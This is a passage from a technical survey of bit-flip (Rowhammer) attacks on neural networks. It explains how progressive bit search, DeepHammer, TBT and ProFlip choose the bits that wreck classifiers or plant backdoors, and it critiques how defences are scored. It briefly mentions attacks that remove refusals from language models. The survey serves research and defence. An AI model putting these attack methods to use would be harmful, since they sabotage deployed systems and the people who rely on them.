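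For backdoor attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on inputs that carry the trigger. Attacks on language models have other goals and need other measures. *BitHydra* (2025), an attack that makes a model ramble to waste computing time, reports the average length of the answers and the share that reach the maximum length. Attacks that remove a model's refusals need a judge, often another language model, to rate the text, and a stricter judge would give the same flips a lower ASR.

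An attack that must leave other inputs unaffected is harder than one without that constraint, but its published flip count can be lower. Velčický and colleagues tested an attack that makes a model mistake one class of image for another. Against an 8-bit VGG-11 with ten classes, it took 83 flips on average. A stealthy version, which tries to keep the other classes correctly classified, took 5.6, but its average attack success rate was 5.8%. It used few flips because it stops after three consecutive steps without improvement, which usually happened before it succeeded.

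The flip count also depends on the number format. One exponent flip can ruin a model with 32-bit floats, so its count is a poor guide to the count for an 8-bit model. Counts for 8-bit and 4-bit weights can't be reliably converted either. In the random-guess experiments by Velčický and colleagues, ResNet-20 needed fewer flips with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit weights (15 against 19), but ResNet-18 needed more (171 against 104).

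Finally, most of these counts come from simulations, where every chosen bit flips and no other bit does.

### Flips planned, flips caused and pages hammered

A count from a real machine can measure planned flips, total flips or hammered pages. Planned flips are the bits the attacker means to change. Total flips also include collateral flips, which the same hammering causes without the attacker planning them. Roy and colleagues count total flips by comparing each page before and after hammering. Hammered pages are those the attacker must place on suitable memory and then attack.

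The number of flips an attack plans can differ greatly from the number it makes. In the Micron test by Roy and colleagues, *Don't Knock!* made 3,409 flips on 112 pages when run against the image classifier VGG-16. The attack plans at most one flip per page, so a paper could describe it as needing about a hundred flips or more than three thousand.

The number of planned flips measures how sensitive the model is. Clean accuracy depends on all the flips caused, since the model runs with all of them in place. *BridgeHammer* (2026) makes the same point about attacks that choose ideal bits first and look for suitable memory afterwards. It instead treats all the flips on its chosen pages as part of the backdoor. The number of pages largely determines how long the hammering takes.

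Concentrating the flips in fewer pages can make an attack harder. An attacker who needs to flip ten specific bits has an easier time if each bit is in a different page than if all ten are in one, because a physical page with even two flippable cells in the right places is very rare. This problem doesn't arise for an attacker who can use whichever cells in a page can be flipped.

### Extra flips as a score for defences

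Researchers often score a defence by how many more flips an attack needs when the defence is in place. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a defence for language models, lists greater attack effort among its design goals. This measure makes sense because a defence succeeds if the attack needs more flips than an attacker can make in the memory. But the score is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong.

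DeepNcode stores each weight in a longer code, chosen so that changing one valid value into another takes several flips. For example, −1 (1111) and 7 (0111) are one flip apart in ordinary 4-bit storage but seven flips apart in DeepNcode's 7-bit code. Velčický and colleagues report that, averaged over the models and attacks tested, the minimum number of flips an attack needed rose by a factor of 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights, with memory use increasing by 50% to 125%.

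However, they did not attack the protected models. They took the weight changes from attacks on unprotected models and calculated how many flips the same changes would need in the new code. Those attacks tended to flip the top bit because one flip there changes the weight a lot. An attacker who knew about the code would look for large changes that need fewer flips. Changing −1 to 7 takes seven flips, but the code tables in the same paper show that changing −1 to 6 takes only three and moves the weight almost as far. The 7-bit code guarantees at least three flips per changed weight, so it does make attacks harder, but probably by less than its score suggests.

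Aegis, another defence, adds extra classifiers partway through a network and picks one at random to answer each input, so that damage to a late layer affects only some answers. According to Abumandour and colleagues, the 2019 attack needs up to 38.4 times as many flips when a network uses Aegis. For their own attack on ResNet18, Aegis raised the median number of flips needed from 4 to 6. Most of the bits they target lie near the start of the network and affect at least eight of its nine classifiers, so the classifiers fail together. When they retrained the extra classifiers against their own flips, the median rose only to 10.

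No practical search can try every combination of bits, so the number of flips a search finds is never below the true minimum and may be far above it. Suppose a defence leaves the true minimum at 5 but raises the number found from 6 to 60. The defence scores 10, the ratio of 60 to 6, but gives no protection against an attacker with a search that finds the 5-flip attack. The ratio measures protection only if the search comes about equally close to the minimum with and without the defence.

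Hector and colleagues showed that the usual method, progressive bit search, can use far more flips than necessary. It picks one bit at a time by its immediate effect on the model's error. When they put a single convolutional layer, which scans the image with small filters, in front of their fully connected digit reader, the search made almost all its flips in the last layer. Confined to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%. On the digit reader without the convolutional layer, however, confining the search to the first layer increased the number of flips needed to reach 50% accuracy by about 40. A tester therefore has to run the search both with and without the restriction and keep the lower count.

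If a defense only slightly increases the number of flips an attack needs, the increase may be no larger than the differences between copies of the same model. Velčický and colleagues cite a training method, piece-wise clustering, that multiplied the flips needed for an 8-bit ResNet-20 by 2.09. In experiments by Hector and colleagues, retraining ResNet-20 from another random start changed the number of flips needed by a factor of up to 3.9.

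Scoring a defence at a fixed cap on flips avoids the ratio, but the score still depends on the attacker. Abumandour's thesis proposes keeping three copies of the high-precision parameters and taking a majority vote on each value. With 32 random flips spread over the copies, the share of runs in which ResNet-8 lost a tenth of its accuracy fell from 100% to 0.4%. An attacker who can choose exact bits can defeat the vote by flipping the same bit in two copies, which only doubles the number of flips needed.

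A mathematical proof can rule out every attack within a given budget of flips, however the attacker searches. Zhang and colleagues built a program that tries to prove that no attack within the budget can change a quantized network's answer for a given range of inputs. It succeeded for most of the networks they tested, but these were small, with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, and the budgets were one to four flips. By default, the program assumes all the flips are in a single weight or bias, and a proof under that restriction does not rule out an attack that flips one bit in each of two weights.

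## Flips that wreck an image classifier, 2017 to 2025

Engineers have long known that a trained network still works after considerable damage. They can prune it, deleting a large share of its weights, and lose little accuracy, because each answer depends on sums over many weights and an error in one tends to have little effect on the total. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million parameters lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), people usually assumed that networks would tolerate deliberate faults too.

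Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, challenged that assumption by changing a single parameter. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Each score includes a bias, a number that is the same for every image, so raising one class's bias far enough makes the classifier pick that class every time. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also describes their stealthier method, which searches for parameter changes that affect one chosen input and few others. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that Liu and colleagues did not try either attack with real faults. They also counted changed parameters rather than flipped bits, and raising a bias by a given amount could take one flip or several.

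### One flip in a floating-point model

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of a single flipped bit in 19 models with 32-bit float weights. The models were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). In the eight digit models, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn, measuring accuracy each time. The same test on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet models they flipped only the top exponent bit, in samples of 20,000 parameters, and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images.

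A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most of the models had at least one parameter where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

The share is close to half because of ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers to replace negative values with zero. A flip in the top exponent bit turns a small negative weight into a huge negative one, and ReLU usually sets the result to zero. A small positive weight becomes a huge positive one, which overwhelms the other values in the layers that follow. In the remaining model, which used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable. Doubling the width of the layers left the share almost unchanged. Dropout and batch normalization, two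 common training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points.

### The curve for random flips

These shares give a rough curve for an attacker who flips bits at random. Suppose a share q of a model's bits is damaging, meaning that flipping any one of them costs a tenth of the accuracy. One random flip misses all of them with probability 1 − q. If the flips land independently, k flips all miss with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one hit is

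P(k) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable through their top exponent bit. Each parameter has 32 bits, so Hong and colleagues put q at 42.1% / 32, or 1.32%. For an attacker who knows nothing about the weights but can aim at top exponent bits, q is 42.1%.

| Flips (k) | Random bits, q = 1.32% | Top exponent bits of random weights, q = 42.1% |
|---|---|---|
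| 1 | 1.3% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 12.4% | 99.6% |
| 53 | 50.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 73.5% | over 99.9% |
| 226 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

The 1.32% figure is on the low side because it leaves out the lower exponent bits, some of which also do damage, and any damage that builds up from several mild flips. But the formula also assumes that every chosen bit can flip, and a memory cell that only goes from 1 to 0 cannot set a top exponent bit that holds a 0.

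Hong and colleagues then simulated a blind Rowhammer attack on VGG-16, using recorded flips from 12 memory set-ups. They ran the attack 25 times on each set-up, with up to 300 hammering attempts per run, and the flips could fall anywhere in the memory of the program running the model. On the set-up with the most recorded 0→1 flips (21,538), 24 of the 25 runs cut the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. On the one with the fewest (1,365), only one run did, but it removed 99.9% of the accuracy with a single flip. Across all 12 set-ups, an average of 15.6 runs out of 25 cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, because nearly all of its memory held weights.

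An attacker who can target a specific bit needs only one flip, but must first find a suitable memory cell. Across the same 12 set-ups, finding one required hammering between 4 and 4,679 rows, with a median of 64. At 200 milliseconds a row, the search takes from under a second to about 16 minutes. The result was the same for all five ImageNet models, because each has so many vulnerable weights that there is one at almost any position in a page.

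Capping the values that pass between a model's layers is a simple change that helps against random flips. Hong and colleagues did this to AlexNet, an older image classifier, setting the cap at the highest value seen in normal use. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47.3% to 5.3%, with no loss of accuracy. By the formula above, this raises the number of random flips needed for an even chance of damage from 47 to 417. An attacker who knows the weights can still choose to flip a bit in one of the remaining 5.3% of parameters.

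Storing the weights as 8-bit integers gave more protection. In an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, none of the 62,600 parameters was vulnerable to a single flip, compared with 49% in the float version. Flips that are harmless one at a time can still ruin a model together, so the formula is misleading here. With q at zero, it gives no chance of damage however many bits flip.

### How the Bit-Flip Attack chooses its bits

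*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced progressive bit search, a method for finding such combinations. Many later attacks build on it. The search uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of images. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the search looks for flips that raise it.

The gradient of the loss L with respect to a weight w, written ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Standard training software computes it for every weight in one pass. An 8-bit weight with scale s and bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

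w = s × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

so the gradients for its top and bottom bits are

∂L/∂b₇ = −128s × ∂L/∂w  and  ∂L/∂b₀ = s × ∂L/∂w

Suppose s is 0.001 and ∂L/∂w is 2. Flipping the top bit from 1 to 0 raises the weight by 0.128 and the loss by an estimated 0.256. Flipping it from 0 to 1 would lower the loss by the same amount, so this weight is a good target only if its top bit is 1, which means the weight is negative.

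The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every bit, using a batch of images.
2. In each layer, flip the most promising bit, measure the loss, and flip the bit back.
3. Compare the layers and keep the flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the damaged model, until its accuracy is low enough.

The second step is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a top-bit flip moves a weight by half its range. The ranking reduces each round of the search to one gradient computation and one test per layer. Testing every weight bit in an 8-bit ResNet-18 would instead take about 93 million runs of the model per round.

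On ImageNet, 13 flips chosen this way lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. One hundred random flips lowered it by less than 1%.

### Why chosen flips do so much more damage

Chosen flips change weights more than random ones do, but that explains only a little of the difference. A random flip moves an 8-bit weight by an average of about 32 quantization steps, and a top-bit flip moves it by 128, only four times as far.

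The choice of weights and directions matters more. Most weights have little influence on the loss, and a random change is about as likely to lower it slightly as to raise it. Such changes largely cancel out in sums over hundreds or thousands of weights. The search picks the most influential weights and changes them only in the harmful direction. It recomputes the gradients after every flip, so each new flip adds to the damage already done.

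Yao and colleagues noticed that their flips made the damaged models assign almost every image to a single class rather than answer at random. The images used in the search largely determined which class. When they searched with a batch from just one class, 18 flips in ResNet-20 made it assign 99.63% of all test images to that class. This is also why attacked models with ten classes tend to settle near 10% accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer is right for a tenth of the images.

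Protecting the few bits that the search finds is not enough to stop the attack. Yao and colleagues ran the search ten times on VGG-16, each time treating the bits found earlier as protected, and the attack worked about as well in the later rounds. Many combinations of flips are damaging, but they are so rare among all possible combinations that a hundred random flips almost never contain one.

For an attacker who knows the weights, quantization raises the number of flips needed only from one to around a dozen.

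### *DeepHammer* and the limits of real memory

*Bit-Flip Attack* assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues flipped bits with Rowhammer on an ordinary Intel computer with 4 GB DDR3 modules. Hammering each row for 190 milliseconds, they found 35,000 to 47,000 flippable bits in each of the memory's 16 banks, or about 600,000 in total. If that total is for one module, about 17 bits in every million can be flipped. Finding the flippable bits took around five hours per bank, so mapping all 16 banks would take more than three days.

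Their search ranks bits by gradient as before, then checks each candidate against the map. If no page has a cell at the right position that flips in the right direction, the search skips that bit and tries the next. It allows only one flip per page of weights. Finding one set of bits takes about two minutes.

They attacked 12 combinations of 11 networks and four data sets, including two that recognise spoken commands. All the models had 8-bit weights. The table gives the smallest set of flips they found for each.

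| Data | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | LeNet | 90.2% | 10.0% | 3 |
| Speech commands | VGG-11 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Speech commands | VGG-13 | 96.4% | 3.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 89.4% | 10.3% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 84.4% | 10.5% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 21 |
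| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 0.2% | 2 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 57.0% | 0.2% | 18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 72.8% | 0.2% | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.2% | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 0.2% | 24 |

These are best cases for the attacker. The search produced several sets of bits for each model, and three of those for VGG-16 required 13, 18 and 20 flips. The three flips for VGG-11 are far fewer than the 73 that Hector and colleagues needed on their own VGG-11, but 73 is an average over 25 attacks on five trained copies.

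Hammering the three sets of flips for VGG-16 took 66, 82 and 96 seconds, or about five seconds per flip, and every attack in the table finished in under ten minutes. Over 70% of the chosen flips for VGG-16 went from 1 to 0, the direction that does almost no harm to a floating-point weight. An attacker can therefore use memory cells that flip in either direction against an 8-bit model.

It is less clear how much the limits of the memory raised the number of flips. *DeepHammer* needed 24, 23 and 23 flips for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, roughly twice the 13, 11 and 11 that *Bit-Flip Attack* reported, but the two papers may also differ in how they quantized the models and which images they used for the search. Yao and colleagues made a more direct comparison on ResNet-20, where the search took 20 flips without the memory limits and 21 with them. On memory this vulnerable, the limits may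 add very few flips.

The attack gets harder as flippable bits become rarer. If 600,000 of them are spread evenly over 4 GB, a given weight bit has about nine pages where it can flip in the right direction. Yao and colleagues repeated the search with random samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their map of flippable bits. At 1%, only about one weight bit in eleven has a suitable page, and at 0.1% about one in 110. AlexNet and VGG-11 still fell to the accuracy of random guessing at 0.1%, but VGG-16 did not. ResNet-20 stopped at 15.75% accuracy with the 1% sample, and the attack on it failed at 0.1%.

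The scarcity of flippable bits hinders attacks on ResNet-20 most, because its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 pages and the search has few alternatives when the best bits are unavailable. VGG-16 has 138 million weights in more than 33,000 pages. A large model gives the attacker more bits to choose from, which partly offsets any robustness that comes with its size. Doubling the width of ResNet-20's layers did make it harder to wreck, and it still had 14.2% accuracy after 30 flips.

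A weaker form of hammering, which uses only one neighbouring row, gave similar results. It produced only 3,344 flippable bits, but these were enough to wreck AlexNet with seven flips and VGG-11 with six. They were not enough to wreck VGG-16 or ResNet-20.

### Attacks with partial knowledge of the weights

*DeepHammer* needs the exact weights and a batch of suitable images. Hong and colleagues had already found one way around needing the exact weights. Companies often build a private model by retraining only the last layers of a public one, and every vulnerable parameter that Hong and colleagues found in the public model's unchanged layers was also vulnerable in the private model. But their experiments used float models, where one flip is enough.

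Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, attacked 8-bit models knowing only some of the weights. Their attack, B3FA, first uses Rowhammer to learn some of the victim's bits. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data around it, so an attacker can infer those bits from flips in nearby memory. This takes many rounds, and recovering 90% of the parameters takes about twice as long as recovering 70%.

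B3FA fills in each missing bit so that the weight is as close to zero as possible, which is a good guess because most trained weights are small. It then ranks the network's filters, the small groups of weights that scan an image for a pattern, by the size of their weights relative to the size of the filter. In the highest-ranked filter, it flips the top bit of the largest weight. For example, a stored 120 becomes −8, which nearly erases the weight. The attack then updates the ranking and repeats. It uses no gradients, so it needs no images.

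With 80% of the parameters recovered, 20 flips lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network, from 69.84% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Guessing would score 1%. With 60% recovered, 20 flips lowered accuracy only to about 50%, and 100 flips lowered it to about 8%. The larger ResNet-50 kept around 40% accuracy after 100 flips at the same recovery rate. Ghavami and colleagues ran ten trials for each model on different DDR3 memory devices, and the results varied more when less of the model was known.

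Ghavami and colleagues also compared B3FA with the 2019 gradient search on ResNet-50. With 90% of the parameters recovered, 20 of B3FA's flips reduced accuracy by 44%, while 100 flips from the gradient search reduced it by at most 2%. The comparison favours B3FA, because they filled in the missing bits at random for the gradient search. A wrong guess for a top bit moves a weight by half its range, and thousands of such errors would spoil the gradients. A fairer test would have given both attacks the same close-to-zero guesses. With all the weights known, the two attacks did about equally well, even though B3FA had no images.

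### Flips in compiled program code

Software such as PyTorch reads a description of a network and calls general-purpose routines to run it. A deep learning compiler instead turns the network into a dedicated program, with its layers and loops written out as machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping bits in this code can do as much damage as flipping bits in the weights, and that the attacker doesn't need to know any of the weights.

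Researchers compiled 16 programs with two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow, and tested the code bits one at a time. For a classifier, they called a bit vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced the model to guessing without crashing it. Depending on the program, 0.52% to 7.54% of the code bits were vulnerable, an average of 16,599 per program. One compiled ResNet-50 had 8,091 vulnerable bits among 311,808, in code that would fit in ten pages of memory.

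One flip can do this because the same few instructions process huge amounts of data. Chen and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand. In one, a flip changed which register an instruction compared with a limit, so every thread skipped the layer as if it had no work to do. In another, a flip shifted a write by two bytes, and the program later read a value of about 0.69 as 170 million. Storing the weights in 8 bits does not protect against such errors. The quantized programs had a smaller share of vulnerable bits, at most 2.2%, but their code was longer, and each still had more than 11,000 vulnerable bits.

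To attack a model with unknown weights, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks of the same structure on random noise, compiled them and looked for bits vulnerable in all ten. This took an average of 41.4 hours per program. About 70% of the bits they found also worked on the victim, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen code bits.

They then attacked nine programs five times each on a computer with an 8 GB Samsung DDR4 module. A search of 256 MB had found 17,366 flippable bits, or about 8 per million. The attacks took an average of 1.4 flips and caused no crashes. They succeeded on the first flip in 71.1% of the runs and within three flips in 95.6%. The formula for random flips gives almost the same result. With q at 70%, the chance of success is 70% after one flip and 97.3% after three. Quantized models took 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average, and the worst run took four.

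Chen and colleagues contrast their average of 1.4 flips with 14.3 for the 2019 attack and 12.25 for *DeepHammer*. The gap is real but hard to measure, because *DeepHammer*'s average includes ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, while all nine of these programs sorted images into ten classes. Chen and colleagues also describe their single-bit attacks as the first of their kind, although Hong and colleagues had wrecked float models with one flip in 2019. The new finding is that one flip can be enough for a quantized model. Defences that check the weights for tampering do not detect the attack, because the weights never change.

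## Targeted errors and backdoors in image classifiers, 2020 to 2025

An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and still read every other sign correctly, has far fewer useful bit flips to choose from than one who only wants to wreck the classifier and can use any flip that does damage. Most flips that push stop signs towards the wrong answer also affect other images, so the attacker has to avoid those side effects or use more flips to cancel them.

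A targeted-error attack makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker on ordinary images, such as one photograph or all the photographs of one class. A backdoor attack does so only on images that carry a trigger, usually a small square patch that the attacker designs to work with the flipped bits.

### The constrained objective

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, wrote the problem down most clearly. Let b be the model's weight bits and b̂ the bits after the attack. The attacker tries to

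minimise L_aim(b̂) + λ × L_rest(b̂), subject to d(b, b̂) ≤ k

L_aim is the loss on the targeted inputs, calculated as if the attacker's wrong answer were the right one. L_rest is the ordinary loss on a sample of other images. The Hamming distance d is the number of positions where two bit strings differ, which here is the number of flips, and k is the maximum number of flips allowed. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the other images. In a wrecking attack, the objective has only one term, the ordinary loss on all inputs, and the attacker tries to raise it.

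Suppose a model scores a photograph of a hen 9 for "hen", 7 for "duck" and 4 for "goose", and the attacker wants it classified as "goose". Bai and colleagues use the highest score among the wrong classes, here 7, as a reference. Their loss, L_aim, reaches zero only when the "goose" score is above the reference and the "hen" score is below it, each by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, the loss starts at (7 − 4 + 1) + (9 − 7 + 1) = 7.

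The attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and number of flips therefore trade off. With k fixed at 20, Bai and colleagues kept an ASR of 100% as long as λ was below 20. Larger values of λ protected the other images better, but more attacks failed. A larger k can improve both ASR and clean accuracy, so a flip count is hard to interpret without those two figures.

Finding the best flips is hard because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues change only the last-layer weights that feed the scores of the true class and the target class. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, those weights still contain 8,192 bits, and there are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of them. Progressive bit search picks bits one at a time. Bai and colleagues instead let every bit take fractional values and add two conditions. Each value must lie between 0 and 1, and the whole list of values must lie at a fixed distance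 from the point where they all equal ½. Only a list made up entirely of 0s and 1s meets both conditions. Their method alternates between lowering the loss and pulling the values back towards these conditions.

### Turning hens into geese

In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped one bit at a time, using progressive bit search almost unchanged except that each step keeps the flip that most lowers the attacker's loss. They tested three goals on 8-bit ImageNet models, with "hen" as the class to attack and "goose" as the attacker's desired answer. The table gives the average number of flips and the remaining accuracy over three runs. The attack success rate was at least 98.7% in every case.

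| Goal | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.0% |
| Every image becomes "goose" | 32.6 flips, 0.2% | 21 flips, 0.1% | 17.3 flips, 0.1% |
| Hens become "goose", other classes ignored | 16.7 flips, 32.1% | 9.3 flips, 23.7% | 13 flips, 1.2% |
| Hens become "goose", other classes protected | 27.3 flips, 59.5% | 40.3 flips, 58.3% | 45.3 flips, 34.0% |

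In ResNet-18, redirecting only images of hens to another class takes about half as many bit flips as redirecting all images, and preserving accuracy on the other classes takes about ten more. In the best-known result, flipping 27 of the 88 million weight bits made the model classify every hen as "goose" and left it with 59.35% accuracy. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy would notice this loss of nearly ten percentage points, or about one in seven of the images it used to get right.

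The "every hen" result also came from a small sample. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, and Rakin and colleagues used 25 of the hen images to search for the flips and the other 25 to measure the attack success rate. The number of flips varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.7 for ResNet-18 and 30.3 for ResNet-34.

Rakin and colleagues tested every pair of classes on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. The version of the attack that protects other classes needed fewer than ten flips for most pairs. In ResNet-20, its success rate was above 97% for every pair, but accuracy after the attack ranged from 31.3% to 88.3% across pairs. In the much larger VGG-11, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 90.1%. They think a larger model makes it easier to find flips that satisfy both parts of the attack's objective.

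Storing the weights in fewer bits had no consistent effect. For one pair of classes in ResNet-20, the protective version took 4.4 flips with 8-bit weights, 1.6 with 6-bit, 16.4 with 4-bit and 19.6 with 2-bit. The 4-bit model was left with the lowest accuracy, 12.8%, while the 2-bit model kept 84.6%.

Attacks with the simplest goal, sending every image to one class, lowered ResNet-20 to 10% accuracy with four flips, while the 2019 search for general damage needed 28 on the same model. Yao and colleagues had noticed that wrecked models usually end up choosing one class anyway. Aiming for a particular class from the start takes fewer flips, so the earlier counts for wrecking a model are well above the minimum.

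In the protective version, all the chosen bits were in the last layer of ResNet-20 and VGG-11. When that layer could not be changed, all three versions still worked by flipping bits in other layers, and each needed fewer than 30 extra flips.

Rakin and colleagues also carried out three attacks with Rowhammer on a computer with 8 GB of DDR3 memory:

- Two flips in VGG-11 sent 98.6% of one CIFAR-10 class to another and left 80.6% accuracy.
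- Two flips in ResNet-20 sent 88.9% of all images to one class.
- Eleven flips in MobileNet-V2 turned 96.8% of hens into geese, but left only 2.2% accuracy.

The hammering took less than 30 seconds. Only the VGG-11 attack was designed to preserve accuracy on the other classes, so the hens-to-geese result, with 59.35% accuracy, comes from simulation.

### One photograph at a time

TA-LBF, the attack by Bai and colleagues, has the narrower aim of changing the answer for a single photograph. They ran it on 1,000 photographs from each data set, one attack per photograph, and every attack succeeded on every model. They call this an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but because each attack targets one input, the figure is a run success rate, meaning the share of attack runs that succeeded.

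| Data and model | Flips, 8-bit weights | Accuracy, 8-bit | Flips, 4-bit weights | Accuracy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5.57 | 92.2% → 88.2% | 5.25 | 91.9% → 87.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 7.37 | 69.50% → 69.41% | 7.96 | 66.77% → 66.69% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 69.89 | 73.31% → 73.28% | 69.72 | 71.76% → 71.73% |

Halving the number of bits per weight hardly changes the number of flips needed. Bai and colleagues attribute the higher number for VGG partly to its wider layers. A score that sums 4,096 products depends less on each one than a score that sums 512.

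The side effects are tiny on ImageNet and noticeable on CIFAR-10. The attack alters the scores of two classes, out of 1,000 in ImageNet and 10 in CIFAR-10.

Neither TA-LBF, which chooses all the bits together, nor T-BFA, which chooses them one by one, reliably finds the smallest set of flips. Bai and colleagues' results clearly favored TA-LBF. When they adapted T-BFA to single photographs, it took 24.6 flips on the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet-18 and succeeded only 79.3% of the time. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on other models and got mixed results. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, TA-LBF took 73.2 flips on average and T-BFA took 38.3. On an ImageNet ResNet-34, TA-LBF took 6.9 and T-BFA took 17.4.

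Piece-wise clustering, the training method that roughly doubled the number of flips needed to wreck a ResNet-20, had a larger effect against TA-LBF. It raised the number of flips the attack needed from 5.57 to 18.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.37 to 51.1 on ImageNet, though every attack still succeeded. Doubling the width of the layers added only one to three flips.

Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip any bit, but the bits their attack flips are close together. The 512 weights for one class score in an 8-bit ResNet-18 take up 512 bytes, so the seven or eight flips usually fall in one or two memory pages. An attacker can rarely flip such a combination of bits in real memory.

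### Backdoors with 84 flips and 12 flips

In a backdoor attack, the attacker can change the input as well as the weights. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, were the first to insert a backdoor by flipping bits in a deployed model. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the neurons in the second-to-last layer that most affect the target class's score.
2. Design a patch that drives those neurons to a high value, set at 10, whatever the rest of the image shows.
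3. Retrain the weights that connect those neurons to the target class, so that images with the patch go to that class and other images keep their labels.

The flips are the bits that differ between the old and new weights. The attacker chooses how many weights to retrain, which determines the number of flips. The table shows results for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 9.76% of the image. The model was 91.9% accurate before the attack.

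| Weights changed | Flips | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.9% | 82.3% |
| 48 | 173 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 145 | 623 | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.6% | 89.2% |

The usual figure for this attack, 84 flips, comes from the second row, where the model has lost almost ten points of accuracy. Going from 84 flips to 413 restores nearly seven of those points but raises the ASR by only 1.3 points, so most of the extra flips go towards hiding the attack.

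A larger patch also helps the attacker. With about 630 flips, enlarging the patch from 6.25% to 11.82% of the image raised the ASR from 89.4% to 96.0% and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 90.6%. However, people and filters can spot a larger patch more easily.

*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the count to 12 flips on the same type of model. Its ASR was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. A fair comparison is with the 413 flips that TBT needed to keep a similar clean accuracy. Roy and colleagues list the 84 and 12 flips as results for ResNet-20, but both papers used ResNet-18, which has 40 times as many weight bits.

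ProFlip relies more on the patch, which it designs both to excite the chosen neurons and to push the unmodified model towards the target class. Before any bits were flipped, the patch had an ASR of 51% on ResNet-18 and 84.6% on a VGG-16. On the VGG-16, 16 flips raised the ASR to 94.8%. After designing the patch, ProFlip finds the most influential weight, tries 20 possible values for it, keeps the best one, and repeats the search until the ASR passes 94%.

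The size of the patch has a large effect on how many flips are needed.

| Patch, share of image | ASR with no flips | Flips | ASR after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 25.7% | 42 | 91.1% |
| 7.91% | 34.5% | 8 | 94.1% |
| 9.76% | 51.0% | 12 | 96.5% |
| 11.82% | 66.3% | 3 | 96.6% |

The target class matters too. With the patch at 9.76%, the count ranged from 4 flips to 12 across the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

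The 12 flips are harder to produce than their number suggests, because they all fall in two weights, five in one and seven in the other. Even for the weight with five, an attacker would need a physical page with five flippable cells in one particular byte, each flipping in the right direction. ProFlip chooses a weight's new value regardless of how many bits must flip, and counts the differing bits only afterwards.

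*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) limited how visible the trigger is as well as the number of flips. The attack optimises the flips together with the trigger, which slightly changes the image's colours and shifts its pixels.

### One flip per page

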